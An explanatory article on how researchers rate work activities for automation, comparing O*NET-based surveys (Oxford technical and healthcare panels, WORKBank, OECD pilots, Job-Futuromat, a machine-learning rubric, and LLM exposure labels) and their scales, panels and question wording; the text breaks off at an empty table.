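# Rating work activities for automation: how surveys measure what could be automated and what people want automated

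## What an automation rating of a work activity is

An automation rating of a work activity is a number that summarizes how far a panel of people think machines could do the activity, or how far they would like machines to do it. Researchers collect these ratings to estimate which parts of people's jobs technology could take over and which parts workers would gladly give up. Some panels are made up of experts in artificial intelligence (AI), robotics or related fields, and others are made up of workers who do the activities they rate.

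*Towards better healthcare* (Frühwirt and Duckworth, 2019) rates work activities on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). A 2 means that a person would still do most of the work, and a 3 means that a machine could do most of it but would still need a person. Healthcare workers gave the activity "Enter patient or treatment data into computers" a score of 2.57, and technical experts gave it 3.21.

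A score like 2.57 expresses a panel's opinion of the technology of the late 2010s, on a scale that the researchers drew up. It is not the percentage of the work that a machine could do, and it is not a forecast. *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019), which reports the survey that supplied the technical experts' answers, describes the exercise as "nowcasting". Both figures come from statistical models that the researchers fitted to the panels' answers, not from simple averages, and such a model can produce a score even for an activity that no panel member rated.

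### Occupations, tasks and work activities

The wording of the activity comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists each occupation's tasks and the skills, knowledge and abilities it needs. A task is a detailed statement of work that belongs to one occupation. For example, one task O*NET lists for medical records specialists is to enter a patient's demographic details, the course of the disease, and the procedures and treatment into a computer. A work activity (formally a "detailed work activity") is a more general description that groups similar tasks across occupations. The records specialist's task falls under "Enter patient or treatment data into computers".

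Singulariki's *Enter patient or treatment data into computers*, a web page that republishes O*NET data from 2026, lists 11 tasks from eight occupations under this activity. Physical therapists record a patient's progress, pharmacy technicians calculate and enter medication charges, and radiation therapists enter data that regulate a dose. Audiologists program cochlear implants, which hardly anyone would think of as data entry. A rater who sees only the activity's title has to give one answer for all these tasks, and most raters will presumably picture a clerk at a keyboard. When their model gave some activities questionable scores, Duckworth and colleagues thought that an activity's title may miss a critical nuance of its tasks.

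The example is fairly typical in size. Release 31.0 of O*NET, which came out in August 2026, contains 1,016 occupation titles, 18,838 tasks and 2,087 work activities, with 24,087 links between tasks and activities. An average work activity therefore includes between 11 and 12 tasks, and some tasks belong to more than one activity. According to O*NET's *DWA Reference*, each detailed work activity belongs to exactly one broader intermediate activity, which belongs to exactly one general activity. Data entry for patients falls under "Process digital or online data", which falls under "Working with Computers".

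Not all researchers use these terms the same way. *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes detailed work activities as adding up to broader tasks, which reverses O*NET's order. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check which unit the raters saw.

The levels also affect how to interpret the opening scores. Frühwirt and Duckworth asked healthcare workers about the activities of their own occupations. The participants were mainly doctors, dentists, psychologists, and occupational and respiratory therapists, and none of the eight occupations that now share the data-entry activity is on the list. O*NET may have linked the activity differently in its 2016 edition, which the survey used, but 2.57 looks like a prediction from how doctors and therapists rated other activities, not a score based on medical records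 specialists' answers. The technical experts' score is only slightly better supported. They rated tasks from 70 occupations, which include only one of the eight, pharmacy technicians.

### Automatable, automated, exposed, desirable

In these surveys, an activity is automatable to the extent that existing technology could do it, whether or not anyone uses the technology for that purpose. The two Oxford surveys count any kind of technology, including ordinary software and machinery as well as AI. Raters choose from several answers rather than yes or no, because a machine may be able to do most but not all of an activity.

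An activity is already automated when machines do it in practice. One hospital may have software that enters laboratory results into patients' records while another pays someone to type them in, but the activity is equally automatable in both. Duckworth and colleagues mention unfavourable economics, limited data and the lack of a performance measure as possible reasons why people still do automatable work. In a review of methods for predicting automation, the research organisation Epoch AI adds that firms often have to rearrange the surrounding work before a machine is useful. Successful automation is therefore about the best evidence that an activity is automatable, whereas the fact that people still do it is only weak evidence that it is not.

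Exposure to AI is a looser standard than automation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counts a task as exposed if a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. By this standard, all 11 tasks under the data-entry activity are exposed, six with the model alone and five only with additional software, according to Singulariki. This is compatible with a score of 2.57, even setting aside the years of technical progress between the two studies, because a task can be exposed while a person still does it. For example, a physical therapist who finishes her notes in half the time by dictating them is still keeping the record herself.

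The word "exposure" is also used much more broadly than this definition. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call nearly all attempts to score work for automation "exposure measures", and conclude that there is no agreed interpretation of the scores. High exposure might mean that an occupation will vanish, that it will change, or that its workers will need retraining. With a rating of automatability, one can at least go back to the question and see what the raters thought they were answering.

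Desirability, unlike feasibility, concerns what people want. Raters suppose that a machine could do the activity completely and then state how much they would welcome it. In Frühwirt and Duckworth, healthcare workers' desirability score for data entry is 3.58 on a scale of 1 to 4, between desirable and very desirable. Their feasibility score, estimated with the same model-based method, is 2.57, which suggests that they are keen to have data entry automated but doubt whether a machine could do it. The difference between the two scores does not measure unmet demand, because a step of feasibility and a step of preference have no common unit, even though both scales have four steps.

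### From whole occupations to tasks

Early work on AI and automation used a coarser unit, the whole occupation. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne had AI researchers judge whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then fitted a statistical model to the answers and applied it to the remaining occupations. The model used nine O*NET variables representing perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence, which were thought to be difficult for machines.

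The trouble with the method is that a single yes or no has to cover every task in an occupation. Epoch AI observes that technology has enormously changed the work of secretaries and software engineers without fully automating either occupation. A rater judging "secretary" has to weigh typing against calming an angry visitor, and nobody else can see how she did it. Economists also had a theoretical objection, which was that a single label hides how technology shifts tasks within an occupation. In the models that many of them now use, a firm assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so these shifts happen long before the occupation disappears.

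Several groups therefore analyzed tasks rather than whole occupations, and they typically found a much smaller share of employment at high risk than Frey and Osborne had. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used data on individual workers' tasks, but they still inferred the automatability of those tasks from Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations. Duckworth and colleagues, including Osborne, asked technical experts about the automatability of each task.

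One problem with rating tasks is that a task list describes work as people organise it now, and a powerful technology may make some of those tasks pointless instead of performing them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find this limitation in exposure measures generally. Researchers also disagree about how finely to divide work. Frühwirt and Duckworth had raters score work activities directly, which they thought might produce more reliable data than inferring activity scores from task ratings. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, chose tasks, arguing that isolated activities such as tracking goods or translating information do not reflect anyone's actual responsibilities. The cochlear implants lend some support to this argument. But a task rating applies to only one occupation, and there are nine times as many tasks as activities to rate.

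### Three surveys and their scales

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from three surveys: the Oxford technical survey, by Duckworth and colleagues; the Oxford healthcare survey, by Frühwirt and Duckworth; and a survey by Shao and colleagues at Stanford, whose database is called WORKBank. WORKBank covers 844 tasks that people do on computers, in 104 occupations. It concerns AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out work in several steps, using other programs as tools, but cannot act physically.

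| | Oxford technical survey | Oxford healthcare survey | WORKBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Duckworth and colleagues | Frühwirt and Duckworth | Shao and colleagues |
| Year | 2019 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Raters | 156 technical experts | 150 healthcare workers | 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts |
| Ratings | 4,599 | 2,608 for automatability, 2,278 for desirability | 7,016 task ratings by workers before filtering; at least two experts per task |
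| Unit rated | Task | Work activity | Task |
| Questions | Automatability | Automatability and desirability | Desirability (workers), automatability (experts), human involvement (both) |
| Scale | 1 to 4, or "unsure" | 1 to 4, or "unsure" | 1 to 5 |

WORKBank's figure of 7,016 comes from 1,678 participants. Shao and colleagues then dropped every occupation with fewer than ten participants, which left the 1,500 workers. Their question about human involvement was how much a person would need to collaborate with the AI system for the task to go well. The Oxford surveys have no equivalent question.

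All of these scales are ordinal, meaning that the answers have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. On the Oxford scale, a rater who moves from 1 to 2 accepts that a machine could do some small part of the work, while one who moves from 3 to 4 accepts that it could do the work without any person, which may be a much larger step for an activity in a hospital. The numbers are labels that the researchers attached to the answers, and 1, 2, 3 and 10 would have preserved the order just as well.

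Averaging the ratings treats the steps of the scale as equally far apart. If half a panel answers 1 and half answers 3, the average is 2, which nobody answered, and it would change if the researchers numbered the steps differently. Duckworth and colleagues objected to averaging the experts' answers to a task for this reason and combined them by another method, though they still reported decimals. Shao and colleagues average the workers' ratings. With either method, 3.21 can be read as higher than 2.57, but the difference of 0.64 has no meaning as an amount of automation.

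The scales also differ in length. The Oxford scale has four steps and no middle answer, so raters must favor one side unless they choose "unsure", whereas WORKBank's five-step scale lets them choose a midpoint. A 3 on the Oxford scale means that a machine could do most of the work, while a 3 in WORKBank means that a worker wants the task automated "moderately". Converting both scales to the same length would therefore not make their ratings equivalent.

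## Choosing the activities and the people who rate them

The Oxford technical survey collected about 13 ratings per task. At that rate, rating all 18,838 tasks in the current O*NET database would take almost 250,000 answers, so researchers ask their panels about only a small part of the list. Their choice of tasks affects the results, since almost any panel will probably give office tasks higher scores than nursing tasks.

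### Selecting tasks from O*NET

For the Oxford technical survey, Duckworth and colleagues chose 70 occupations and took the five tasks that O*NET rates as most important in each. They wanted the occupations to cover the whole range of skills, knowledge and abilities in the database, and they preferred large ones that the experts rating them would know something about. The list includes bus drivers and bartenders, but also acupuncturists, singers and crossing guards. Each expert received five occupations, or 25 tasks. The 156 experts gave 4,599 answers, an average of more than 29 each, so some of them presumably rated a second set.

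This is a sensible way to train a statistical model that has to predict scores for every kind of work. But the raw answers aren't a representative sample of the work people do, because five tasks for acupuncturists count as much as five for freight laborers, who are far more numerous.

The five-task rule also tends to leave out paperwork, because few people would call it the most important part of a professional job. For lawyers, the top five tasks are representing clients in court, presenting evidence, selecting jurors and arguing motions, studying the law, and interpreting it for clients. Three of these are courtroom work, and none involves drafting a contract or recording billable hours. In Duckworth and colleagues' model, activities that need more clerical knowledge tend to get higher automatability scores, so the experts' direct ratings probably make professional occupations look harder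 to automate than their full task lists would.

In the Oxford healthcare survey, Frühwirt and Duckworth asked workers to rate all the activities of their own occupation. Surgeons rated 17 and clinical psychologists 14. The surgeons' list includes operating on patients, but also peripheral activities such as scheduling appointments, ordering supplies and sterilizing equipment, each of which counts as much as surgery.

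This survey included people from only 19 of the 97 occupations that the researchers wanted to score, and no nurses, pharmacists or technicians took part. The missing occupations matter most for the desirability scores. The model's desirability score for "Clean medical equipment or facilities" is 3.53 out of 4, but it reflects the wishes of doctors and other professionals who presumably leave most of the cleaning to others. People who clean for a living might rate it lower.

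Shao and colleagues built WORKBank by filtering the whole database, which then held 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to identify and remove occupations that don't mainly involve using computers and tasks that a person couldn't finish on a computer. They also removed tasks that people do less than about once a month and tasks not labeled as core or supplementary. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

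The occupation filter is crude because GPT-4o saw only a job title and had to answer yes or no, and a "no" removed all of the occupation's activities. If it answered "no" for physical therapists, the filter removed their record-keeping along with their hands-on treatment, even though an AI agent might take over typing up notes. WORKBank therefore probably misses much of the paperwork of people who work mainly with their hands or face to face.

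The task filter kept some borderline tasks, such as storing completed documents "in appropriate locations" and tracing passengers' lost baggage. But it removed most physical work, as Shao and colleagues intended, and therefore most of the tasks that a program without a body cannot do. An average over the remaining tasks therefore does not represent work in general. The frequency rule probably raises scores a little further, because tasks people do once or twice a year, such as renegotiating a lease, tend to be less routine.

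The last cut depended on whether the researchers could recruit enough workers, mostly online, rather than on the nature of the work. Requiring at least ten participants per occupation removed 183 of the 287 occupations and left 844 tasks, under 5% of the original list. If people recruited this way are more comfortable with software than others who work on computers, WORKBank will overstate how much computer workers want automation. Shao and colleagues found that their panel's spread across economic sectors resembled that of the US workforce, but this does not show that the occupations within each sector are typical. Because the minimum applies to occupations rather than tasks, and each participant rated only about four tasks on average, an individual task can have far fewer than ten ratings.

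### Describing work in other ways

All three surveys depend on O*NET's descriptions of American jobs. For *The Future of Healthcare* (2020), a study of general practices (family doctors' clinics) in England, Willis, Duckworth and colleagues wrote their own task list. Willis spent about a week in each of six practices, watching and questioning staff as they worked, and checked his list with a focus group at the end of each visit. By the later visits, he was finding no new tasks. The team later surveyed a seventh practice, where staff marked which of 15 tasks listed for their occupation they actually did. The study took more than 350 hours of fieldwork. The final list had 137 tasks, of which the researchers counted only 29 as clinical.

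Fieldwork of this kind records details that a national database misses. A task that receptionists did in one practice might fall to secretaries or administrators in another, and some doctors came in on their days off to do paperwork. But fieldwork covers fewer workplaces. It took a year to study six of the more than 7,000 practices in England, and the researchers chose those six for variety, not as a representative sample.

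Even with the new list, the study relied on O*NET because no expert rated the observed tasks. The team matched each task by hand to O*NET's work activities, and a model trained on the Oxford technical survey then predicted how automatable it was. The matches were not always one-to-one. For example, writing notes about a prescription renewal and passing the job to a doctor could correspond to five activities, including typing documents and assigning work.

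Willis and colleagues concluded that existing technology could do most or all of about 44% of the administrative tasks in general practice, but could not take over any occupation entirely. They excluded clinical tasks, partly because O*NET describes office work better than clinical work. The 44% is a share of the tasks listed, so it doesn't measure how much working time could be automated. A scanning clerk may spend all day on one task, while an administrator does many. The fieldwork is strong evidence that staff do these tasks, but it provides no evidence that machines could do them.

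Tests that people take to qualify for an occupation are another source of tasks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried them in two pilot studies in 2022. In the first, described in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, 12 computer scientists rated 13 tasks from German and American tests for six occupations. They stated how confident they were that AI could carry out each task, and their average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%.

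The experts found many of the exam materials ambiguous. One task was to create a 3D model of a part with design software, but the experts could not tell from the description whether the part belonged to a cup or a car. Some searched the internet to find out what the work involved.

Most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. Average confidence was 35% for a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% for chemical waving (perming hair), which was described thoroughly. A short description may leave out the difficult parts of a task. But a manicure may also be easier, since it involves less risk than working with chemicals on someone's head. The pilot's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a survey could test them by giving half the panel a short description of each task and the other half a long one. This matters for surveys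 that use O*NET's work activities, whose titles are often under ten words. The Oxford healthcare survey relied on such titles, though its raters knew the work.

For the second pilot, the OECD kept nine of the tasks and added videos and a revised analysis of each job. The experts found the videos useful, especially for unfamiliar work. They had much more trouble with the new questions about separate capabilities, such as fine motor skills or social and emotional sensing. Many answered "don't know" because they found the categories and scales confusing.

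Rating capabilities still appeals to researchers because there are so few of them. Lassebie and Quintini, in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), another OECD study, had AI experts rate about 100 skills and abilities. They then used O*NET to work out which occupations require them, so they did not have to sample occupations. They found that technology could automate several high-level cognitive skills, but even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable. This does not conflict with the 44% from general practice, because the two percentages measure different things. A single task usually requires several skills, and a worker may need the same skill for a dozen tasks.

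Skills are hard to rate because their difficulty depends on the task. Handling rigid boxes and handling human hair both take dexterity, but a robot that can do the first may fail at the second. Someone who rates a skill on its own has to imagine a task that uses it, and nobody else knows which task they imagined. In the second OECD pilot, the experts' ratings of AI's capabilities differed from task to task, and some experts were unsure whether to judge AI's ability in general or in the specific task.

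### What each kind of rater knows

The choice of panel also affects the ratings. For instance, technical experts rated healthcare activities as more automatable than healthcare workers did, and the ratings alone do not show which group was right. The three surveys assembled their panels in quite different ways.

| Panel | How the researchers found them | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford technical survey: 156 experts | Online survey sent to academics and people in industry | Specialists in machine learning, robotics and related fields, 97% with relevant academic experience |
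| Oxford healthcare survey: 150 workers | Not stated in the 2019 paper | Members of 19 healthcare occupations |
| WORKBank: 1,678 workers before filtering | Prolific (1,060), Upwork (184), and LinkedIn, flyers and word of mouth (434) | People in the US, who rated only tasks they said they had done |
| WORKBank: 52 experts | Word of mouth | PhD students in language technology or AI agents, computer science PhDs with AI expertise, and practitioners with hands-on experience |

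Technical experts know what machines can do, including what has worked only in a laboratory, but they may know very little about the job. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues argued in *The Future of Health Care* (2019), the protocol for the general-practice study, that this hardly matters. They reasoned that rating basic tasks takes little or no knowledge of the field, and that an expert in doubt can choose "unsure".

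The OECD's first pilot is evidence against this. Some experts, including robotics specialists, were unfamiliar with metalwork or cosmetology and said they found it hard to compare the tasks' demands with what robots can do. They had detailed test materials for some of these tasks, which probably helped them notice what they did not know. An expert who reads one line about a familiar-sounding job has less reason to choose "unsure". Some of the OECD experts proposed pairing an AI expert with a specialist in the occupation, at least when working out how to redesign tasks around AI. The same arrangement might help with ratings, though it would double the number of people needed.

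Technical experts also disagree with each other. In the same pilot, one expert's average confidence over the 13 tasks was 30% and another's was 73%. The four robotics specialists were more confident on average than the other eight, although with so few people this may be chance. A panel's mix of specialties can therefore affect its scores. About half the responses from the Oxford experts came from the US, the UK and Germany, and the rest came from 30 other countries. WORKBank's experts were specialists in the technology they were judging, but 25 of the 52 were PhD students and 14 worked or studied at Stanford, where the project was based. People who work so closely together may overlook the same things.

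Experts also have a stake in the answers. They build the technology and may be inclined to believe in it, and they usually have nothing to lose if other people's jobs become automatable, but they may when the jobs are their own. In the Oxford technical survey, programming and technology design were among the three job characteristics that most lowered an activity's score. Duckworth and colleagues remarked that their experts were either relatively safe from automation or wrong to think so. Experts were not protecting their own trade six years later, when WORKBank's experts most often judged that an AI agent could handle computer programmers' tasks entirely on its own.

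Workers know the exceptions to how their tasks usually go. In general practice, Willis and colleagues saw administrative tasks turn into clinical ones that required medical knowledge, which an outsider would not guess from a phrase like "Process healthcare paperwork". Frühwirt and Duckworth similarly argue for asking people who spend much of their lives on the activities being rated. But workers often lack an up-to-date idea of the technology. A doctor whose hospital runs on old software may judge all software by it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the workers they surveyed may not have been fully aware of what AI could do, which is why they had experts rate automatability.

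Workers also have mixed incentives. Shao and colleagues note that some may hold back honest answers because they worry about their jobs or about surveillance. Workers may also find it unflattering to call their own work automatable. In a 2018 survey that Willis and colleagues cite, family doctors doubted that technology could outperform people at most of their central tasks, including diagnosis and referrals. Their doubts may reflect expertise, self-interest or both.

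For desirability, the case for asking workers is much stronger, since nobody knows better what they want. But workers can speak only for themselves. Frühwirt and Duckworth note that patients might have different preferences. For example, a doctor may be glad to automate a conversation that her patient would rather have with a person.

Researchers can recruit paid crowds of workers through websites such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. These sites let researchers reach a hundred occupations in a few months, but researchers often have to rely on participants' own accounts of their jobs, and participants may want to finish quickly. On Prolific, Shao and colleagues accepted only employed US nationals who spoke fluent English and used a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work. They also restricted each participant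 to occupations in the industry listed on their profile. On Upwork, they required only that people be in the United States.

Everyone then answered five open questions about their work, by voice if they liked. Open answers are harder to fake than ticked boxes. Before rating each task, people said whether they had done it before. If they had not, they skipped the remaining questions about it, so pretending to know a task saved no time. Someone who had done a task once, years ago, could still rate it, but Shao and colleagues also recorded how expert people felt and how much of their day the task took up.

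No such screen removes self-selection. People who are curious about AI are probably more likely to take a survey about it, and attitudes to AI affect the answers. With income, experience and many other characteristics held constant, workers who strongly agreed that AI relieves tedious work rated their desire for automation about a quarter of a step higher on the five-step scale than those who strongly disagreed. That difference is not large, but it applies to every task. To protect privacy, Shao and colleagues did not link people's recruitment source to their ratings, so no one can check whether the Prolific participants answered differently from those who came through LinkedIn.

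### Checking a sample

The quickest way to check a published score is to see whether anyone on the panel does the work being rated. For example, no nurse contributed to the healthcare workers' automatability score of 2.05 for "Establish nursing policies or standards".

The Oxford technical experts rated 314 work activities, according to Willis and colleagues. Duckworth and colleagues scored 2,067, so about 85% of the scores are for activities the experts did not rate. A reader interested in a particular activity should check whether the experts rated it.

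Missing answers can also skew the results. The OECD left "don't know" out of its averages, as is common, but people are most likely to give that answer about work they do not understand. The average for an obscure task may therefore come from a few confident people. In the Oxford healthcare survey, workers gave 330 fewer ratings of desirability than of automatability. Those missing ratings would matter much more if they were concentrated on a few sensitive activities than if they were spread evenly.

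Readers of a study that compares two panels should check that both rated the same things. WORKBank's workers and experts did, but the two panels' lists in the Oxford surveys share only one occupation, general internists.

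## Asking how automatable an activity is

Two panels that know an activity equally well can still rate it very differently if they are asked different questions. Researchers have asked raters whether technology could automate an activity, whether the activity has features that suit machine learning, how much a person would still have to contribute, and how much time a machine would save. Raters always have to decide some details for themselves, such as how good the work must be.

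### Asking directly

In the Oxford technical survey, Duckworth and colleagues showed experts a list of tasks and asked: "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" For each task, the experts chose one of these answers:

- Not automatable today (scored as 1)
- Mostly not automatable, with a person doing the larger part of the work (2)
- Mostly automatable, but not without a person (3)
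- Completely automatable today (4)
- Unsure

The word "mostly" covers quite different situations. The third answer fits both software that settles nine insurance claims out of ten and passes the tenth to a clerk, and software that prepares every claim for a clerk to finish. An employer would need far fewer clerks with the first than with the second.

The word "exists" is just as vague. An expert might say that a technology exists once a laboratory has demonstrated it, or only once a company sells it. She might also count a machine that nobody has built, if all its parts are available. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that automation is still poorly defined at this level of detail. For example, they wonder whether replacing a single activity is the same as replacing a chain of them.

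Germany's Job-Futuromat uses a much stricter standard. The Institute for Employment Research, part of the country's Federal Employment Agency, runs this online tool, which covers about 4,000 occupations. Experts classify each of an occupation's core tasks as automatable or not. According to Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, a task qualifies only if a computer or computer-controlled machine could perform it "fully automatically" with current technology. The occupation's score is then a simple percentage:

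automatability = (automatable core tasks ÷ all core tasks) × 100

The result is easier to interpret than an average on the Oxford scale because it is a count of tasks. But the formula gives no partial credit, so an occupation scores 0% if a machine could almost finish each of its ten tasks. The formula also treats all core tasks as equally frequent.

Even with a strict definition, the scores depend on how strictly the experts apply it. Tax clerks score 100%, which Brüll and colleagues find plausible because existing software supports their core activities, such as bookkeeping, payroll and filing sales-tax returns. But a clerk may still have to operate that software. If the experts took payroll software as proof that payroll can run fully automatically, they applied a lower standard than the definition suggests.

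Brüll and colleagues asked German tax advisors what percentage of the core activities in four tax occupations could be automated. In the paper's main comparison, the advisors' answers were lower than the Job-Futuromat's scores, so Brüll and colleagues concluded that employers underestimate automatability. Some advisors may have underestimated the software, but others may have known it well and taken "automated" more literally than the experts did.

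### Rating an activity's features instead

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated activities for "suitability for machine learning" instead of asking directly how automatable they were. Machine learning here means programs that improve at a task through experience. The researchers found it "daunting" to imagine every way of automating a task, since this would mean "matching wits with the collective ingenuity of all the world's entrepreneurs", and it seemed easier to define what machine learning could do. Their rubric is a fixed list of 23 statements about an activity. Raters respond to each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the responses into a suitability score.

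The 23-item rubric grew out of an earlier one by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, which MIT IDE's *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017) describes as having 21 items, so both numbers appear in discussions of the method. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) lists some of the factors in the longer version, including whether a machine can read the task's inputs and outputs, how abstract and how routine the task is, how much data is available, and how much is at stake. All 23 items have equal weight, and low stakes raise the score. MIT's *Reinventing Jobs* gives two items as questions about whether the task requires complex, abstract reasoning and whether it requires wide-ranging conversation. A yes to either presumably lowered the score.

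Raters don't need to know anything about AI to answer such questions, because the researchers who choose the statements supply the knowledge of the technology. In *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe (2019) explain that machine-learning experts validated the rubric and a team at MIT tried it on a representative set of tasks. Paid online workers then rated the full list. Ten people scored each activity, according to Brynjolfsson's *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* (2020). These raters drew on their knowledge of the work, or at least a layperson's impression of it.

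A rubric can go out of date even if new experts apply it, because its criteria stay the same. A new panel answering the Oxford question today could take recent AI into account, but one using the 2018 rubric would still have to count wide-ranging conversation against an activity, even though chatbots now converse about almost anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognized that they would have to update the rubric as machine learning advanced.

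The two methods can also rank the same activities differently on the same day. One reason is that an average can hide a single obstacle that prevents automation. Suppose an activity gets a 4 on 22 statements and a 1 on the last, because it requires a physical skill that no machine has. Its average is 89 ÷ 23, or 3.87, which would put it in the top quarter of the activities that Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored. An expert who answered the direct question would notice the obstacle and might well choose "Not automatable today".

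Brynjolfsson's 2020 slides contain a partial remedy. To estimate the wages paid for work that machine learning might affect, he counted only activities that were in the top tenth for overall suitability and also scored above 4 for measurability. High scores on other features therefore could not make up for a low measurability score. Researchers could set a similar minimum for any feature they consider essential.

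The rankings also differ because the rubric covers only machine learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated extensive physical activity as a challenge for that technology, whereas the Oxford experts could consider any machine. The model trained on the experts' answers gave sewing the highest possible score. In *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab later announced plans for similar rubrics for other technologies, such as robotics.

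Stakes also affect the two scores differently. Under the Oxford question, an expert who is convinced that software can read an X-ray doesn't have to lower her rating because a mistake would be serious. In the rubric, high stakes automatically count against the activity. They give a hospital good reason to hesitate before using the software, but they don't make the X-ray harder to read.

Asking well-informed experts directly seems better than using a rubric for estimating whether a machine could do a whole activity, because experts can give a single obstacle the weight it deserves. The rubric's advantage over an expert's rating is that anyone can see which features produced the score.

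Some researchers now ask about people's abilities without mentioning automation. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), participants imagined equipping a robot helper for a broad activity such as "Researching" or "Checking". They picked the five capabilities it would need most, such as working memory, and distributed points among them by importance. The results show which capabilities the work demands, but researchers need separate evidence about which of these AI has.

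### Asking what is left for people to do

WORKBank's AI experts rated each task on how capable current AI agents were of automating it and how much human involvement it would require. Shao and colleagues report that the experts used "the same rubrics" as the workers. This is puzzling for the capability rating, because the workers were asked how much they wanted AI to do the task, and the experts cannot have been answering that question. The paper gives no other wording, so readers know that a 5 means high capability but not what distinguishes a 3 from a 4.

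The scale for human involvement, which Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale, is much better documented. They asked workers how much collaboration with the AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and offered five possible answers.

| Level | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | No collaboration needed | The AI agent does the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | Limited collaboration needed | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
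| H3 | Moderate collaboration needed | Agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | Considerable collaboration needed | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | Essential collaboration needed | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

This scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, so H1 is the most automated level. Shao and colleagues regard H1 and H2 as suited to automation, and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation, in which AI helps people with their work instead of replacing them.

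The levels mix two questions. H4 and H5 describe what an agent cannot do without a person, while H3 describes what the two could achieve together. An agent may be able to finish a task alone and still do it better with a partner, as Shao and colleagues note earlier research found for certain tasks. An expert could therefore rate a task as fully within an agent's capability and also choose H3 without contradicting herself, so an H3 rating does not always indicate a limit of the technology.

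The workers' version is also ambiguous. The question is about the collaboration that would be needed, but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as the level of involvement that workers desire. Some participants probably rated what the task needed, while others rated what they wanted. Before answering, all of them considered whether the task involved physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specialized knowledge, and empathy or communication. This may have made their answers more thoughtful, but it also reminded them of four reasons to keep a person involved.

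Another way to measure partial automation is by the time it would save. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had raters assume that they were workers of average expertise with access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. They could also use a laptop and any existing tools mentioned in the task. The model could read and write text but could handle only about 2,000 words of context, and it knew nothing about the past year unless someone told it. Raters then chose one of four labels:

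- E0, no exposure: the model cannot cut the time for the task by at least half at the same quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can do so.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be.
- E3, exposure through images: the time falls significantly if a system that can view, caption and create images is also available.

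Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 with E2 for their analysis. They call the threshold of a 50% time saving "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it mainly because raters would find it easy to interpret. They also set it high partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than raters imagined. When they labeled tasks themselves, they found that the threshold closely matched whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

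The threshold of halving the time creates sharp differences between similar cases. If a task takes an hour, a tool that cuts it to 29 minutes makes it exposed, but one that cuts it to 31 does not. Time spent checking the machine's work should count too, since the task isn't finished until its quality is right. Raters may easily forget this because they picture the machine writing a report in seconds and not the person who has to read it afterwards.

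### What raters have to imagine

| Format | Technology | Human help | Quality | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford question | Any | Described in the answers | Not stated | Today |
| Job-Futuromat | Computers and computer-controlled machines | None | Not stated | Current technology |
| Machine-learning rubric | Machine learning | Not stated | Not stated | Near term |
| WORKBank, experts | AI agents that cannot act physically | Described in the Human Agency Scale | "Effectively" | Early 2025 |
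| Time-saving threshold | A language model, with or without added software | A worker of average expertise uses the model | Same as without the model | 2023 model, plus software not yet built |

None of these formats specifies how much the automation may cost. A robot that folds laundry for $1,000 a shirt would satisfy the Job-Futuromat's definition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their rubric leaves out economic, legal and cultural obstacles, and Brüll and colleagues make a similar point about the Job-Futuromat. This is reasonable if researchers want to measure what is technically possible. But raters who aren't told to ignore cost may still consider it, some more than others.

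Eloundou and colleagues are the most explicit about quality. They count the quality as equivalent if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped. This test works well for a sales letter but less well for a patient's record, where the recipient may not notice an error until it has done harm.

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and the language model GPT-4 apply their labels. They noticed that, even with several pages of instructions, the raters tended to have trouble with three kinds of tasks. Some, such as meetings and negotiations, would require several people to change their habits. Others, such as counseling, are subject to rules or norms that call for human judgment or empathy. Existing technology could already do the rest.

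Restaurant reservations are an example of this last kind. Booking websites already automate them, so they clearly rate a 4 under the Oxford question. They are harder to rate under the time-saving threshold, because a language model adds little to a website that already works. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the activity E2 in their instructions, reasoning that someone could build software that lets the model use the website. A rater who measured the time saved against the website instead of a phone call could just as well have chosen E0.

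### One activity in five formats

One example shows the practical effect of these differences. A medical records specialist enters patients' details and treatment into a computer. Suppose her hospital can buy a program that reads doctors' notes and fills in the record. It gets most entries right, but she has to check every record and correct any errors. With the program, an hour's work takes her 24 minutes. The answers below are hypothetical, but each follows the rules of its format.

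| Format | Answer | Headline |
|---|---|---|
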